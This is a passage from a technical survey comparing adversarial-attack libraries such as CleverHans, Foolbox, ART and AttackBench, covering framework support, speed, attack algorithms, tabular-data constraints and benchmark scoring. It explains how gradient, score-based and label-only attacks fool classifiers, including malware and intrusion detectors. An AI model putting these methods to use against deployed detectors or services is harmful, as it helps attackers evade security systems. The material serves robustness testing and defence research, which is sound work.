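A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values. At four bytes per value (32-bit numbers), a batch of 32 images takes about 19.3 MB, and so does its gradient, which has the same shape. If only the model runs on the GPU, each attack step moves 19.3 MB to the GPU and 19.3 MB back, so 1,000 steps move about 38.5 GB. If the whole attack runs on the GPU, the images and results are each transferred only once, for a total of 38.5 MB.

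How much copying slows an attack depends on how long the model takes to compute a gradient. Suppose the connection carries 10 GB a second, so that copying takes about 3.9 milliseconds per step. Copying then nearly doubles the running time if computing a gradient takes 4 milliseconds, but adds only about 4% if it takes 100 milliseconds.

Catal and Günther (2024), in *AdvSecureNet*, timed 20 steps of PGD over the CIFAR-10 training set on a ResNet-50 network. ART took 11.0 minutes, while Foolbox 3, CleverHans and AdverTorch each took between 3.6 and 3.9. Exchanging data with NumPy probably explains little of this gap of more than seven minutes. The training set has 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, so exchanging all of them and their gradients 20 times moves only about 25 GB, which takes 2.5 seconds at 10 GB a second. Batch size, arithmetic on the CPU and extra calls to the model are more likely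 causes. ART also has a PyTorch version of PGD that avoids NumPy inside the attack loop, and Catal and Günther don't state which version they timed.

An attack can behave differently across frameworks even when the attack code is shared, because each framework's wrapper can have its own bugs. Version 2.4.0 of Foolbox fixed the gradients of PyTorch models, which corrected DeepFool for batches of more than one image, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* page. The fault was in the PyTorch wrapper, so DeepFool could have worked properly on a TensorFlow model and failed on the same network in PyTorch.

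### A copy of each attack for each framework

CleverHans 4 supports PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and JAX with separate code for each. The attacks folder has a subfolder for each framework, so PGD for JAX and PGD for PyTorch are different implementations.

With this approach, each user gets code that runs at the framework's full speed, with no wrapper or translation. It also fits CleverHans's purpose of providing reference implementations, because a PyTorch researcher can read the PyTorch version without learning anything else.

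But developers must write every attack up to three times and correct every mistake in up to three places. CleverHans's developers prioritize PyTorch and invite outside contributions for all three frameworks. The repository's listed automatic checks include a test run for the PyTorch code, but they only run the tutorials for JAX and TensorFlow 2. Those tutorials cover FGSM and PGD, so a mistake in another JAX or TensorFlow 2 attack could go unnoticed.

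Two people who report a result for "PGD in CleverHans 4.0.0" may have run different code if they used different frameworks. CleverHans's reporting guidelines cover the version, the attack and its settings, but not the framework, so reports should include that too.

### One code base on a translation layer

Foolbox's developers wanted to keep a single version of each attack without the overhead of going through NumPy. They wrote EagerPy, a package that gives PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and NumPy arrays the same set of operations, and then rewrote Foolbox on top of it as Foolbox 3, released in 2020.

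An EagerPy tensor wraps a framework's own tensor (the framework's term for an array). When an attack calls `x.sum()`, EagerPy calls PyTorch's sum if the wrapped tensor is a PyTorch tensor and TensorFlow's if it is a TensorFlow one. The wrapper contains only a reference to the original data, so the numbers stay on the GPU and the framework does the arithmetic there.

Gradients took more work. Rauber and colleagues adopted JAX's approach and reimplemented it for PyTorch and TensorFlow. The programmer writes the loss as a function and passes it with the input to `ep.value_and_grad`, which returns the loss and its gradient. For the sum of squares at the point (1, 2, 3), for example, it returns 14 and (2, 4, 6). With PyTorch tensors, EagerPy internally marks the input as requiring a gradient and calls `backward`. With TensorFlow tensors, it uses a tape. Imitating PyTorch in JAX would have been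 harder because JAX tensors have no place to store a gradient.

This call makes it possible to write FGSM in a few lines that work in all three frameworks. Here `model` is a Foolbox wrapper, and `x` and `y` are EagerPy tensors containing a batch of images and their labels.

```python
def fgsm(model, x, y, eps):
    def loss_fn(x):
        return ep.crossentropies(model(x), y).sum()

    _, grad = ep.value_and_grad(loss_fn, x)
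    return (x + eps * grad.sign()).clip(0, 1)
```

The function adds up the losses of the whole batch before differentiating. In a normal classifier, one image's loss doesn't depend on another image's pixels, so differentiating the sum gives the correct gradient for every image in one call.

Rauber and colleagues state that EagerPy has virtually no computational overhead, but they report no measurements in the paper. Catal and Günther's timings support the claim for long attacks. PGD took 3.67 minutes in Foolbox and 3.63 in AdverTorch, which works directly in PyTorch. FGSM, which has a single step, took 0.38 minutes in Foolbox and 0.19 in AdverTorch. Foolbox therefore seems to have a fixed overhead per run, which matters less as the number of steps grows.

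A shared code base also means shared bugs. Foolbox 3.3.2 added a variant of PGD that was supposed to use Adam, a popular optimisation method, but according to the next version's release notes, it didn't. Users of all three frameworks had the faulty attack, and one correction fixed it for all of them.

### How much faster Foolbox 3 is

Foolbox's developers added a speed comparison of versions 1, 2 and 3 to the repository with version 3.2.0. In the README, Rauber and colleagues summarize the result as "much faster than Foolbox 1 and 2" without giving figures. Their 2020 paper on the rewrite has no timings either.

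Even with figures, it would be hard to tell how much of the gain came from EagerPy, because the developers changed two other things.

Foolbox 1 attacked one image at a time, so a 1,000-step attack on 32 images called the model 32,000 times. Attacking the images as a batch takes 1,000 calls, and a GPU can often process 32 small images in little more time than one. Version 2 added batching for almost all attacks, and the developers rewrote every attack again for version 3, with what they call real batch support.

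Attacks in the older versions also did more work. They searched for the smallest change that fooled the model and guaranteed that the returned image did so. Rauber and colleagues dropped both the search and the guarantee in the prototype of Foolbox 3 and left the user to check the result. A fixed-budget attack that runs once will be faster than one that repeats itself to find the smallest step size, whatever software it uses.

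Batching and EagerPy are also separate sources of speed in the prototype. It could still use the old wrappers for frameworks other than PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. According to its documentation, these wrappers are slower, but models that use them still benefit from the new batched attacks.

The Foolbox 3 rewrite dropped support for Theano, Lasagne and MXNet, and at first it had fewer attacks than earlier versions. HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, came back in version 3.1. The 2020 paper lists the Pointwise Attack among Foolbox's reference implementations, but the release notes first record its addition to the new code in version 3.3.2, around 2022.

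### Libraries that call other libraries

A library can also rely on other libraries for most of its attack code, as SecML-Torch does with Foolbox and Adversarial Library. It must then put the user's model into a form those libraries accept, translate settings such as the norm, the budget and the number of steps, and convert the results back.

Wrapping another library's attacks is an easy way to offer many of them, and it lets a tester run two implementations of the same attack on one model. The outer library inherits the inner one's bugs, default settings and speed, and an update to the inner library can change the outer one's results. The outer library may not support all the frameworks that the inner one does. For example, Foolbox can attack JAX models, but a library that wraps Foolbox can't if its own model wrapper accepts only PyTorch.

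Attack counts also become hard to interpret. Catal and Günther credit the older SecML library with 39 attacks and explain in a footnote that it supports those of CleverHans and Foolbox. The same table lists 8 attacks for CleverHans and 31 for Foolbox, which add up to 39. Both libraries include FGSM and PGD, so the total counts them twice.

AdvBox builds on Foolbox 1 instead of calling whatever version the user has installed. This protects AdvBox from unexpected changes in Foolbox, but someone has to add later corrections by hand.

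### An attack that only PyTorch users can run

ART combines several of these designs. Its documentation lists 47 different evasion attacks, counting versions of the same attack for different frameworks as one. Nine of them have a version specifically for PyTorch or TensorFlow:

| Attack in ART | NumPy or general version | PyTorch version | TensorFlow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
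| Adversarial Patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feature Adversaries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Imperceptible ASR (speech recognition) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adversarial Texture | No | Yes | No |
| Composite Adversarial Attack | No | Yes | No |
| GRAPHITE, white-box | No | Yes | No |
| Over-the-Air Flickering (video) | No | Yes | No |
| Malware Gradient Descent | No | No | Yes |

The other 38 have no framework in their names and mostly work through ART's NumPy interface. Some of them, such as the Decision Tree Attack, still don't work on every model.

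ART supports TensorFlow and includes the Composite Adversarial Attack, which combines several kinds of alteration, but a tester with an image classifier in TensorFlow 2 cannot run the attack on that model as it stands. The notes for version 1.17.0 on Trusted-AI's *Releases* page describe the attack as "in PyTorch", and the current documentation still lists no other version.

Each way around this has a drawback. The tester could rebuild the network in PyTorch and copy the weights across, but would have to check that both versions give the same outputs, including on altered images. The tester could also attack a different PyTorch model and try the resulting images on the TensorFlow one. Transferred examples usually work less often than direct attacks, so the model would look more robust than it is. Rewriting the attack for TensorFlow would solve the problem, but the result would come from the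 tester's own code and lose the comparability that a shared library is supposed to provide.

Malware Gradient Descent, by contrast, has only a TensorFlow version, so somebody with a PyTorch malware detector cannot use it.

ART's release notes suggest that its support has shifted towards PyTorch. Version 1.13 added three methods for augmenting training data, each for NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch. Between versions 1.15 and 1.17, the developers added three forms of adversarial training and the Composite Adversarial Attack only for PyTorch. They also added some features for TensorFlow in this period, such as a default training loop.

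Framework-specific versions also have their own faults. Until version 1.13.1, the PyTorch implementation of Feature Adversaries, which should have been the faster one, couldn't run on a GPU because it didn't move its data there.

In Foolbox 3, an attack that uses only EagerPy operations becomes available for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX at the same time. This is EagerPy's main practical advantage, and it matters most to people who don't use PyTorch, because developers of the other multi-framework libraries tend to write for PyTorch first.

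### Frameworks by library

The table lists the frameworks and other model types that each library supports. The last column gives the entries from a comparison in *Machine Learning in Python* (Raschka, Patterson and Nolet, 2020), a survey of Python software.

| Library | Version or date | Design | Frameworks | Other models | Raschka and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 4.0.0 | Separate copies | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, JAX | None | TensorFlow, MXNet |
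| Foolbox | 3.3.4 | Translation layer | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | None | TensorFlow, MXNet, PyTorch |
| ART | June 2026 | NumPy wrapper, some framework-specific attacks | PyTorch, TensorFlow 1 and 2, Keras, MXNet | scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, GPy; black-box wrapper | TensorFlow, MXNet, PyTorch |
| AdvBox | 2020 | Wrapper, from Foolbox 1 | PaddlePaddle, PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, MXNet | Caffe2, CNTK, Chainer and MATLAB models, black-box only | TensorFlow, MXNet, PyTorch, PaddlePaddle |
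| AdverTorch | 2019 | Single framework | PyTorch | None | Not included |
| Torchattacks | 2020 | Single framework | PyTorch | None | Not included |
| DeepRobust | 2020 | Single framework | PyTorch | None | Not included |
| MindArmour | 2022 | Single framework | MindSpore | None | Not included |
| SecML-Torch | Current documentation | Calls other libraries | PyTorch | None | Not included |

GPy, in ART's row, is a package for Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a measure of uncertainty with each prediction.

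Raschka and colleagues write that CleverHans works with TensorFlow and PyTorch, and that DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for testing attacks and defences, works only with MXNet, but their table lists MXNet and not PyTorch for CleverHans, and only PyTorch for DEEPSEC. The mismatch is probably a slip, because swapping the labels of the table's PyTorch and MXNet rows would remove it. The other three libraries have a "yes" in both rows, so the swap would not affect them. Neither the text nor the table describes CleverHans correctly, however. The table covers version 3.0.1, and according to the README, versions up to 3.1.0 supported TensorFlow 1. Rauber and colleagues, also writing in 2020, describe the library as focused solely on TensorFlow.

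Goodman and colleagues published a similar table in their AdvBox paper, with the same five libraries and four frameworks. Both tables mark each framework only as supported or not, so they don't distinguish a library written for a single framework from a wrapper, or show that some attacks are missing. Both also leave out JAX and scikit-learn, although Raschka and colleagues examined Foolbox 2.3.0, which already had a JAX wrapper, and ART had supported models other than neural networks since version 1.0.

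Several of the 2020 entries are now out of date. CleverHans has added support for PyTorch and JAX, and Foolbox has dropped MXNet. The comparison already omitted Theano and Lasagne, which the first version of Foolbox supported. ART's documentation still lists MXNet, but MXNet's developers have retired the framework, so the entry is useful mainly to people with old models.

Support for a framework also depends on its version. CleverHans's developers say they test with PyTorch 1.7, TensorFlow 2.4 and JAX 0.2. Foolbox's developers list PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3, and note that newer versions should generally work. PyTorch has been on version 2 since 2023, so anyone whose model uses a current release should first run a short attack with a known result to check that the library works.

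## Which attacks the libraries contain and what access they need

A library needs framework-specific code mainly to get gradients. Many attacks don't use gradients, so they can run against a model in any framework, or one that isn't a neural network. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), by Nicolae and colleagues, has different model wrappers for different levels of access. The basic wrapper provides only predictions, which is enough for black-box attacks. White-box attacks need a wrapper that also computes gradients, and the Decision Tree Attack needs one that gives access to the trees.

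| What the attacker has | Examples | Does the target's framework matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner | Yes |
| Confidence scores | ZOO, Square Attack | No |
| Final label only | Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | No |
| A similar model | Any gradient attack, run on the similar model | No |

### Minimum-norm attacks that use gradients

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both work with the logits, which are the network's raw class scores before it turns them into probabilities. Write Zₖ(x) for the logit of class k, and let c be the class the model currently predicts. DeepFool estimates how far away the boundary with each other class is:

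> distance to class k ≈ |Zₖ(x) − Z_c(x)| / ‖∇Zₖ(x) − ∇Z_c(x)‖₂

DeepFool estimates the distance from the input to the boundary with each other class, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats. It estimates each distance by dividing the gap between the two classes' logits by the length of the difference between their gradients. Suppose the current class has a logit of 2.0, class A has 1.4 and class B has 0.5, and the gradient differences have lengths of 3 for A and 10 for B. The boundary with A is about 0.6 / 3 = 0.20 away and the boundary with B about 1.5 / 10 = 0.15, so DeepFool moves towards B even though A has the higher logit. The final point often lies exactly on the boundary, so the attack slightly enlarges the total change to push the input across.

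The Carlini-Wagner attack combines the size of the change and the success of the attack in one quantity. For a target class t, it solves:

> minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′) + κ, 0)

The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to success relative to the size of the perturbation. The second term falls to zero once the target class leads every other class by at least κ. With a larger κ, the model misclassifies the adversarial example more confidently, which makes the example more likely to fool other models too. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as (1 + tanh w) / 2 and searches over w, which can take any value.

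The result depends on c. For the three-feature classifier from the first section, with its starting score of 0.15, the untargeted attack with κ = 0 finds a best point whose score is 0.15 − 2.625c when c is small. With c = 0.04 the score is still 0.045, so the attack fails. At about c = 0.057 the best point reaches the boundary, at the same ℓ2 distance of 0.065 as before. Nobody knows the right value in advance for a real network, so the attack repeats the whole optimisation for different values of c. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) allowed up to nine values with 1,000 steps each, which is up to 9,000 gradient computations for one image, compared with 40 for Foolbox's default PGD.

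The elastic net attack adapts the Carlini-Wagner attack to the ℓ1 norm. The Jacobian saliency map attack keeps the number of changed features (the ℓ0 norm) small by changing two features at a time, choosing the pair that most increases the target class's probability.

### Attacks that use confidence scores

Without gradients, an attacker can estimate them. ZOO, which stands for zeroth-order optimisation, is a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that does this one coordinate (one colour value of one pixel) at a time:

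> ∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the quantity to minimise, eᵢ is a change of 1 in coordinate i alone, and h is a tiny step (0.0001 in the original experiments). Each coordinate takes two queries, or calls to the model. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 coordinates, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. With white-box access, the framework computes all 3,072 values in one backward pass.

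Online services also limit queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, cite a limit of 1,800 requests a minute for Google's image-recognition service. At that rate, an attack with 40 full gradient steps would take hours or days:

| Colour image | Coordinates | Queries for one gradient | Time for 40 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 6,144 | 2.3 hours |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 24,576 | 9.1 hours |
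| 299 × 299 | 268,203 | 536,406 | 8.3 days |

ZOO therefore estimates the gradient for 128 coordinates at a time, using 256 queries, and updates only those. For large images, it searches for a 32 by 32 pattern and enlarges it to cover the image. On CIFAR-10, it fooled the model on all 200 test images, with changes only slightly larger than the white-box attack's. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with changes about three times as large as the white-box attack's. The limit of 1,500 rounds allowed up to 384,000 queries per image. In one deliberately hard case, making the network label a bagel as a grand piano, the attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

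Square Attack drops gradient estimation altogether. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search, which tries a change and keeps it if it helps. The ℓ∞ version works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour channel by the full ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position. At first it covers 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and it shrinks on a fixed schedule.
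3. For each colour channel, pick a random sign and set the change inside the square to +ε or −ε.
4. Query the model. Keep the new square if the correct class's lead over the next class has shrunk, and otherwise discard it.
5. Stop when the label is wrong or the queries run out.

With ε = 0.05, the attack fooled a ResNet-50 on every test image the network had classified correctly, using an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. The squares also matter, because the average on ResNet-50 rose to 401 queries when Andriushchenko and colleagues instead changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels with independent signs. They argue that convolutional networks react more strongly to a solid block because they process small patches of neighbouring pixels together.

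These figures aren't directly comparable with ZOO's, because Square Attack is a fixed-budget attack and ZOO is a minimum-norm one. But they show that a black-box attack doesn't need thousands of queries if it doesn't estimate the gradient.

Square Attack is also useful to testers who have gradients, because some defences make gradients uninformative without making the model robust. On one adversarially trained MNIST model with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, robust accuracy was 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts and 2.4% under Square Attack. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences, includes Square Attack for this reason.

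### Attacks that use only the label

When an attack sees only the predicted label, small changes to the input usually have no visible effect, because the label stays the same until the input crosses a decision boundary. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which moves a misclassified image toward the original in random steps and keeps each step only if the label is still wrong. The attack is simple and eventually finds changes about as small as those of gradient attacks, but it makes no use of the steps it rejects.

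HopSkipJump also uses the failures. Each round has three steps:

1. Search between the original image and the current adversarial one, halving the interval each time, until the image is almost exactly on the boundary.
2. Make B small random moves from that point, in directions u₁ to u_B, and record φ = +1 for each one that gives a wrong label and −1 for each one that gives the correct label.
3. Average the directions, weighted by φ, and take a larger step in the resulting direction, which leads further into the region of wrong labels.

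In symbols, with δ for the size of the small moves, the estimated direction is:

> g ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Near the boundary, about half the random moves land on each side. Reversing those that land on the side the attacker doesn't want makes all the moves point roughly away from the boundary, and averaging them mostly cancels their sideways parts. Far from the boundary, every φ has the same value, so the average is only noise. Each round therefore has to begin with the halving search.

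The estimate must become more accurate as the attack progresses. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), which extends the method to classifiers with random outputs, HopSkipJump increases the number of moves in proportion to the square root of the round number. If the first round uses 100, the 25th uses 500, and the first 25 together use about 8,600. A service could also notice so many near-identical images from one customer and block them.

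### Models that only return predictions

Score-based and label-only attacks need only predictions, and ART's black-box wrapper accepts any Python function that returns them. The function below could call a remote service, a decision tree or a network in a framework that ART doesn't support:

```python
from art.estimators.classification import BlackBoxClassifier
from art.attacks.evasion import HopSkipJump

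def predict(x):
    return one_hot(ask_service(x))  # a 1 for the predicted class, 0 elsewhere

model = BlackBoxClassifier(predict, input_shape=(32, 32, 3),
                           nb_classes=10, clip_values=(0, 1))
x_adv = HopSkipJump(model).generate(x)
```

ART 1.0 also had a wrapper that estimates gradients from predictions, so that gradient attacks can run on a model that offers none.

An attack that runs on a model may still be useless against it. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, ran ZOO on a tree-based CatBoost model, and it produced no adversarial examples from 1,000 records. The likely reason is that ZOO estimates gradients from queries only 0.0002 apart, which rarely fall on opposite sides of a tree's threshold, so the estimate is nearly always zero. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump make larger moves, and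 both changed many of the model's predictions, so testing with ZOO alone would have made the model look perfectly robust.

### Transfer from a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the library only has to support the framework of the substitute model, which the attacker chooses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with ZOO on CIFAR-10, using CleverHans code to train the substitute. FGSM examples from the substitute fooled the target 76.1% of the time, and Carlini-Wagner examples 25.3%. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, the rates fell to 11.5% and 5.3%, compared with 96.8% for ZOO. FGSM probably did better than Carlini-Wagner because its budget of 0.4 was nearly 13 times the usual 8/255. The substitute had the same architecture as the target, which helps transfer, but its training started from only 150 images, which works against it.

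Newer transfer attacks change how the attacker computes the perturbation, for example by randomly transforming the image at each step so that the result depends less on the particular substitute model. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) collects 30 transfer attacks and 29 query-based attacks in one code base. It reports 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, each of one attack on one model with one group of settings. Transfer worked better between models trained in the same way. The most efficient score-based attacks also used a substitute model to guide their queries.

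The best performers were CISA when the attacker sees only labels, MCG when the attacker sees scores, SIA for untargeted transfer and Bayesian Attack for targeted transfer. None of these is a standard attack in general libraries. Zheng and colleagues compared BlackboxBench with twelve other libraries, including CleverHans, Foolbox, ART and Torchattacks, and found that these mainly had white-box attacks or early black-box ones. Someone who tests an online service with a general library may therefore underestimate what an up-to-date attacker could do. BlackboxBench covers only image models and norm-bounded perturbations.

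### What the attack counts mean

Owotogbe and colleagues counted the attacks in each tool in January 2026. Other counts of the same libraries give quite different numbers:

| Library | Owotogbe and colleagues | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfit | 82 | |
| ART | 74 | 47 evasion attacks in its documentation |
| Foolbox | 55 | 31, from Catal and Günther |
| Torchattacks | 34 | |
| AdverTorch | 30 | |
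| DeepRobust | 19 | |
| CleverHans | 18 | 8, from Catal and Günther |
| AdvBox | 12 | 6 in its core component |
| SecML-Torch | 5 | |

Part of ART's lead comes from attacks other than evasion. Counting each framework's version of an attack separately raises the count from 47 to 54, and poisoning, extraction and privacy attacks could account for most of the other 20.

Foolbox's total depends on whether one counts an attack separately for each norm. Foolbox has six attacks for PGD and the fast gradient method, because it implements each method separately for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, whereas ART has two, with the norm as a setting. Foolbox's list also includes several attacks that only add random noise. CleverHans has separate copies of its attacks for each framework, which could explain much of the gap between 8 and 18.

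The attack counts also depend on whether they include attacks borrowed from other libraries. Counterfit's count of 82 seems to include them, which makes it higher than the counts for the libraries it borrows from. SecML-Torch's count of 5 seems to leave them out.

Checking whether a library has a strong attack for the access and norm a test requires is more useful than counting its attacks. Raschka and colleagues listed the attacks in five libraries in early 2020, and only FGSM, DeepFool, the Jacobian saliency map attack and Carlini-Wagner, which all need gradients, were in all five. Only Foolbox and ART had the Boundary Attack, and only ART had ZOO, adversarial patches and the Decision Tree Attack. Someone testing a decision tree or a remote service therefore had far fewer attacks to choose from than the libraries' totals.

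### Patches, object detectors and audio

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a camera-based model misclassify whatever scene it appears in. The attacker can change pixels inside the patch by any amount but can't change the rest of the image, so the limit is the patch's area rather than an ε. The patch must work from different distances and angles, so the attack pastes it into many training images at random positions, sizes and rotations, averages the gradients, and updates the patch to raise the average probability of the target class.

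Such attacks can work outside the laboratory. Raschka and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Eykholt and colleagues put small stickers on stop signs. A classifier misread the signs in every laboratory test and in 85% of the video frames from a moving car.

Object detectors need different code, because they return a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. An attacker may want to remove a box, change its label or create false ones, so the loss has to cover the whole list. Speech recognition differs too, because the output is a sentence and a change with a small ℓp norm can still be clearly audible in a quiet passage. ART's Imperceptible ASR attack hides the change under louder sounds at nearby frequencies, where people are unlikely to hear it.

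ART 1.0 had adversarial patches but no attacks on object detectors or audio. Later versions added both, along with attacks on malware detectors and video. So ART is now the broadest of the general libraries for data other than ordinary photographs, especially for PyTorch users.

### Why tables need more than a norm

ART has wrappers for tree-based models, which makes it a natural choice for tabular data such as loan applications or network traffic records. But most of its attacks come from image research, where the size of a change is usually measured with an ℓp norm, and this norm poorly describes which changes to a table are possible.

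The problem is clearest with categories. Models often store a category as one column per option, with a 1 for the option that applies and 0 for the others (a one-hot encoding). If a connection uses TCP, the columns for TCP, UDP and ICMP contain (1, 0, 0). Changing it to UDP gives (0, 1, 0), a change of 1 in the ℓ∞ norm. An attack with an ε of 0.1 can't switch the connection to another protocol. It can only produce values such as (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which don't describe any connection.

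*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the research, divides the necessary constraints into three kinds:

- Mutability: an attacker can't alter some features, such as a person's age or blood type.
- Structure: each value must have the right type, range and encoding.
- Relations between features: a total must equal the sum of its parts, for instance.

Researchers enforce the relations least often, in 28 of the reviewed studies, probably because they are hard to write down. Only 13 studies enforce all three kinds.

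Silva and colleagues measured how attack success changes when adversarial examples must be valid records. Their CatBoost model, which detects network intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features, classified 99.3% of 1,000 test records correctly. The original HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. When Silva and colleagues added a repair step that rounds whole-number features and keeps one value per categorical feature, HopSkipJump changed 42.9% of the predictions, and the Boundary Attack fell from 68.8% to 9.4%. The repair runs after the attack has finished, so it can undo a successful change. A2PM, a method made for tabular data, changed 89.2% and took 0.17 seconds, compared with more than three minutes for HopSkipJump.

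They also built a scoring tool, AURORA, that gives less weight to adversarial examples far from the original record. This adjustment cut the original HopSkipJump's 81.8% to 0.12% and left the repaired version's 42.9% unchanged. The model's worst-case robustness score across attacks was 13 out of 100 against the attacks that respected the constraints, but 73 against the original ones. Counting invalid examples can therefore make a model look too weak, while discounting them without trying a better attack can make it look too strong.

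Even a repaired example may not describe a working intrusion, because the repair checks only the encoding of each category, not whether a real intrusion could work with that combination of protocol and connection state.

*CaFA* (2025) builds the database's constraints into the search and also minimises the attacker's effort, since some fields may be much harder to alter than others. *TabAttackBench* (2025) reports the success rate and four measures of how noticeable a change is: the new record's distance from the original, the number of features altered, how unusual the new record is, and how much the attack alters features that normally vary little.

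ART can enforce some of these constraints. A user can give each column its own minimum and maximum, and several attacks, including PGD and HopSkipJump, accept a mask that keeps chosen features fixed. The user has to write the checks for one-hot categories and relations between columns, and discard or repair the records that fail.

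## Whether the same attack gives the same result in different libraries

PGD is in nearly every attack library, but each library has its own code for it and its own default settings. Two people who both report robust accuracy under PGD may therefore have run different attacks. CleverHans was supposed to prevent this, and the argument that Papernot and colleagues make for it has three steps:

1. Two robust-accuracy scores are comparable only if the same attack produced both. Otherwise the higher score may come from a weaker attack.
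2. A shared reference implementation makes the attack the same for everybody.
3. A high score then reflects a robust model and not a weak attack.

A conclusion about robustness requires an attack that is strong as well as the same in each test. Papernot and colleagues' example of how to report a benchmark gives an accuracy of 97.9% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. Anyone using the same model, data and library release should get that figure again, but the model could still fail against the stronger attack PGD.

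A reference implementation standardises an attack only for people who use the same release with the same settings. Papernot and colleagues advise anyone comparing new results with old ones to use the release that produced the old ones, in case the library's behaviour has changed without anyone noticing. They don't address the later situation, in which half a dozen libraries each have their own version of the standard attacks.

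### How AttackBench compares implementations

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure these differences. They collected implementations of 20 gradient attacks from six libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and Adversarial Library. They also included the inventors' own code where it was available, for a total of 102 implementations.

Cinà and colleagues ran all 102 implementations on the CIFAR-10 test set against five models. One has no defence, one has a certified defence with a mathematical guarantee for small changes, one combines adversarial training with a method for calibrating the model's confidence, one hides its gradients without being robust, and one is a recent adversarially trained model. They also used 5,000 ImageNet images and four models, one undefended and three adversarially trained, but left out many implementations that had done badly on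 CIFAR-10. They give the total as 815 experiments, although their counts for the two datasets (510 and 140) add up to 650.

Each implementation ran with its default settings and could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, forward and backward combined. One step of PGD needs a forward pass to compute the prediction and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so the limit allowed about 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the model counted the passes. Once an attack reached the limit, the wrapper returned the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack could keep running but made no further progress. The wrapper also kept the best adversarial example found at any point, even if the attack returned a worse one.

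Cinà and colleagues made one exception to the rule about defaults. They shortened the Carlini-Wagner attack to fit within 2,000 passes, because most implementations would otherwise use far more.

To find the smallest successful change with a fixed-budget attack, AttackBench runs the attack at ten values of ε for each image. In the ℓ∞ norm, it starts at 1/255, doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success. Once one value has failed and another has worked, it uses the remaining tries to narrow the gap between them. Each try gets a tenth of the passes, or about 100 steps of PGD.

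### The optimality score

The result for each attack and model is a curve of robust accuracy against ε. A stronger attack brings the curve down sooner and leaves less area under it. AttackBench compares this area with that of the best possible attack, which it estimates by taking, for each image, the smallest change that any of the tested attacks found:

> optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

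Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy, A is the area under the attack's curve, and A* is the same area for the best attack. The upper budget ε₀ is the smallest ε at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero. An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at ρ up to ε₀, so its area is ρ · ε₀ and its score is 0. An attack that matches the best one on every image scores 1, or 100%.

Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9, ε₀ is 0.1, and the two areas are 0.05 and 0.03. A useless attack would have an area of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the score is (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.09 − 0.03) = 0.04 / 0.06, or about 0.67. Each area is also the average size of the change the attack needed, counting images the model already got wrong as zero, so this attack needed an average change of 0.05 when 0.03 would have been enough.

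The score depends heavily on ε₀, which a single image can determine. If one image among 10,000 needed a change of 0.2, the areas would hardly move but ε₀ would double. The score would become (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.18 − 0.03), or about 0.87, although the attack did no better on the other images. Scores are therefore more useful for ranking attacks on one model than for comparing models. They also don't measure how much a weak attack would overstate robust accuracy at a particular budget, such as 8/255.

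Averaging the score over the models for a dataset gives what Cinà and colleagues call global optimality.

### APGD under three sets of defaults

The largest published gap is for APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. In the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original code has a global optimality of 90.9%, compared with about 26% for ART's version.

Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starting points, which is five by default in ART and one in the original. If each start runs for 100 steps, testing one value of ε can take 1,000 passes. Two values then use up the allowed passes, and the search stops before testing small values of ε. Averaged over the five models, ART's version made 354 backward passes per image and the original made 755.

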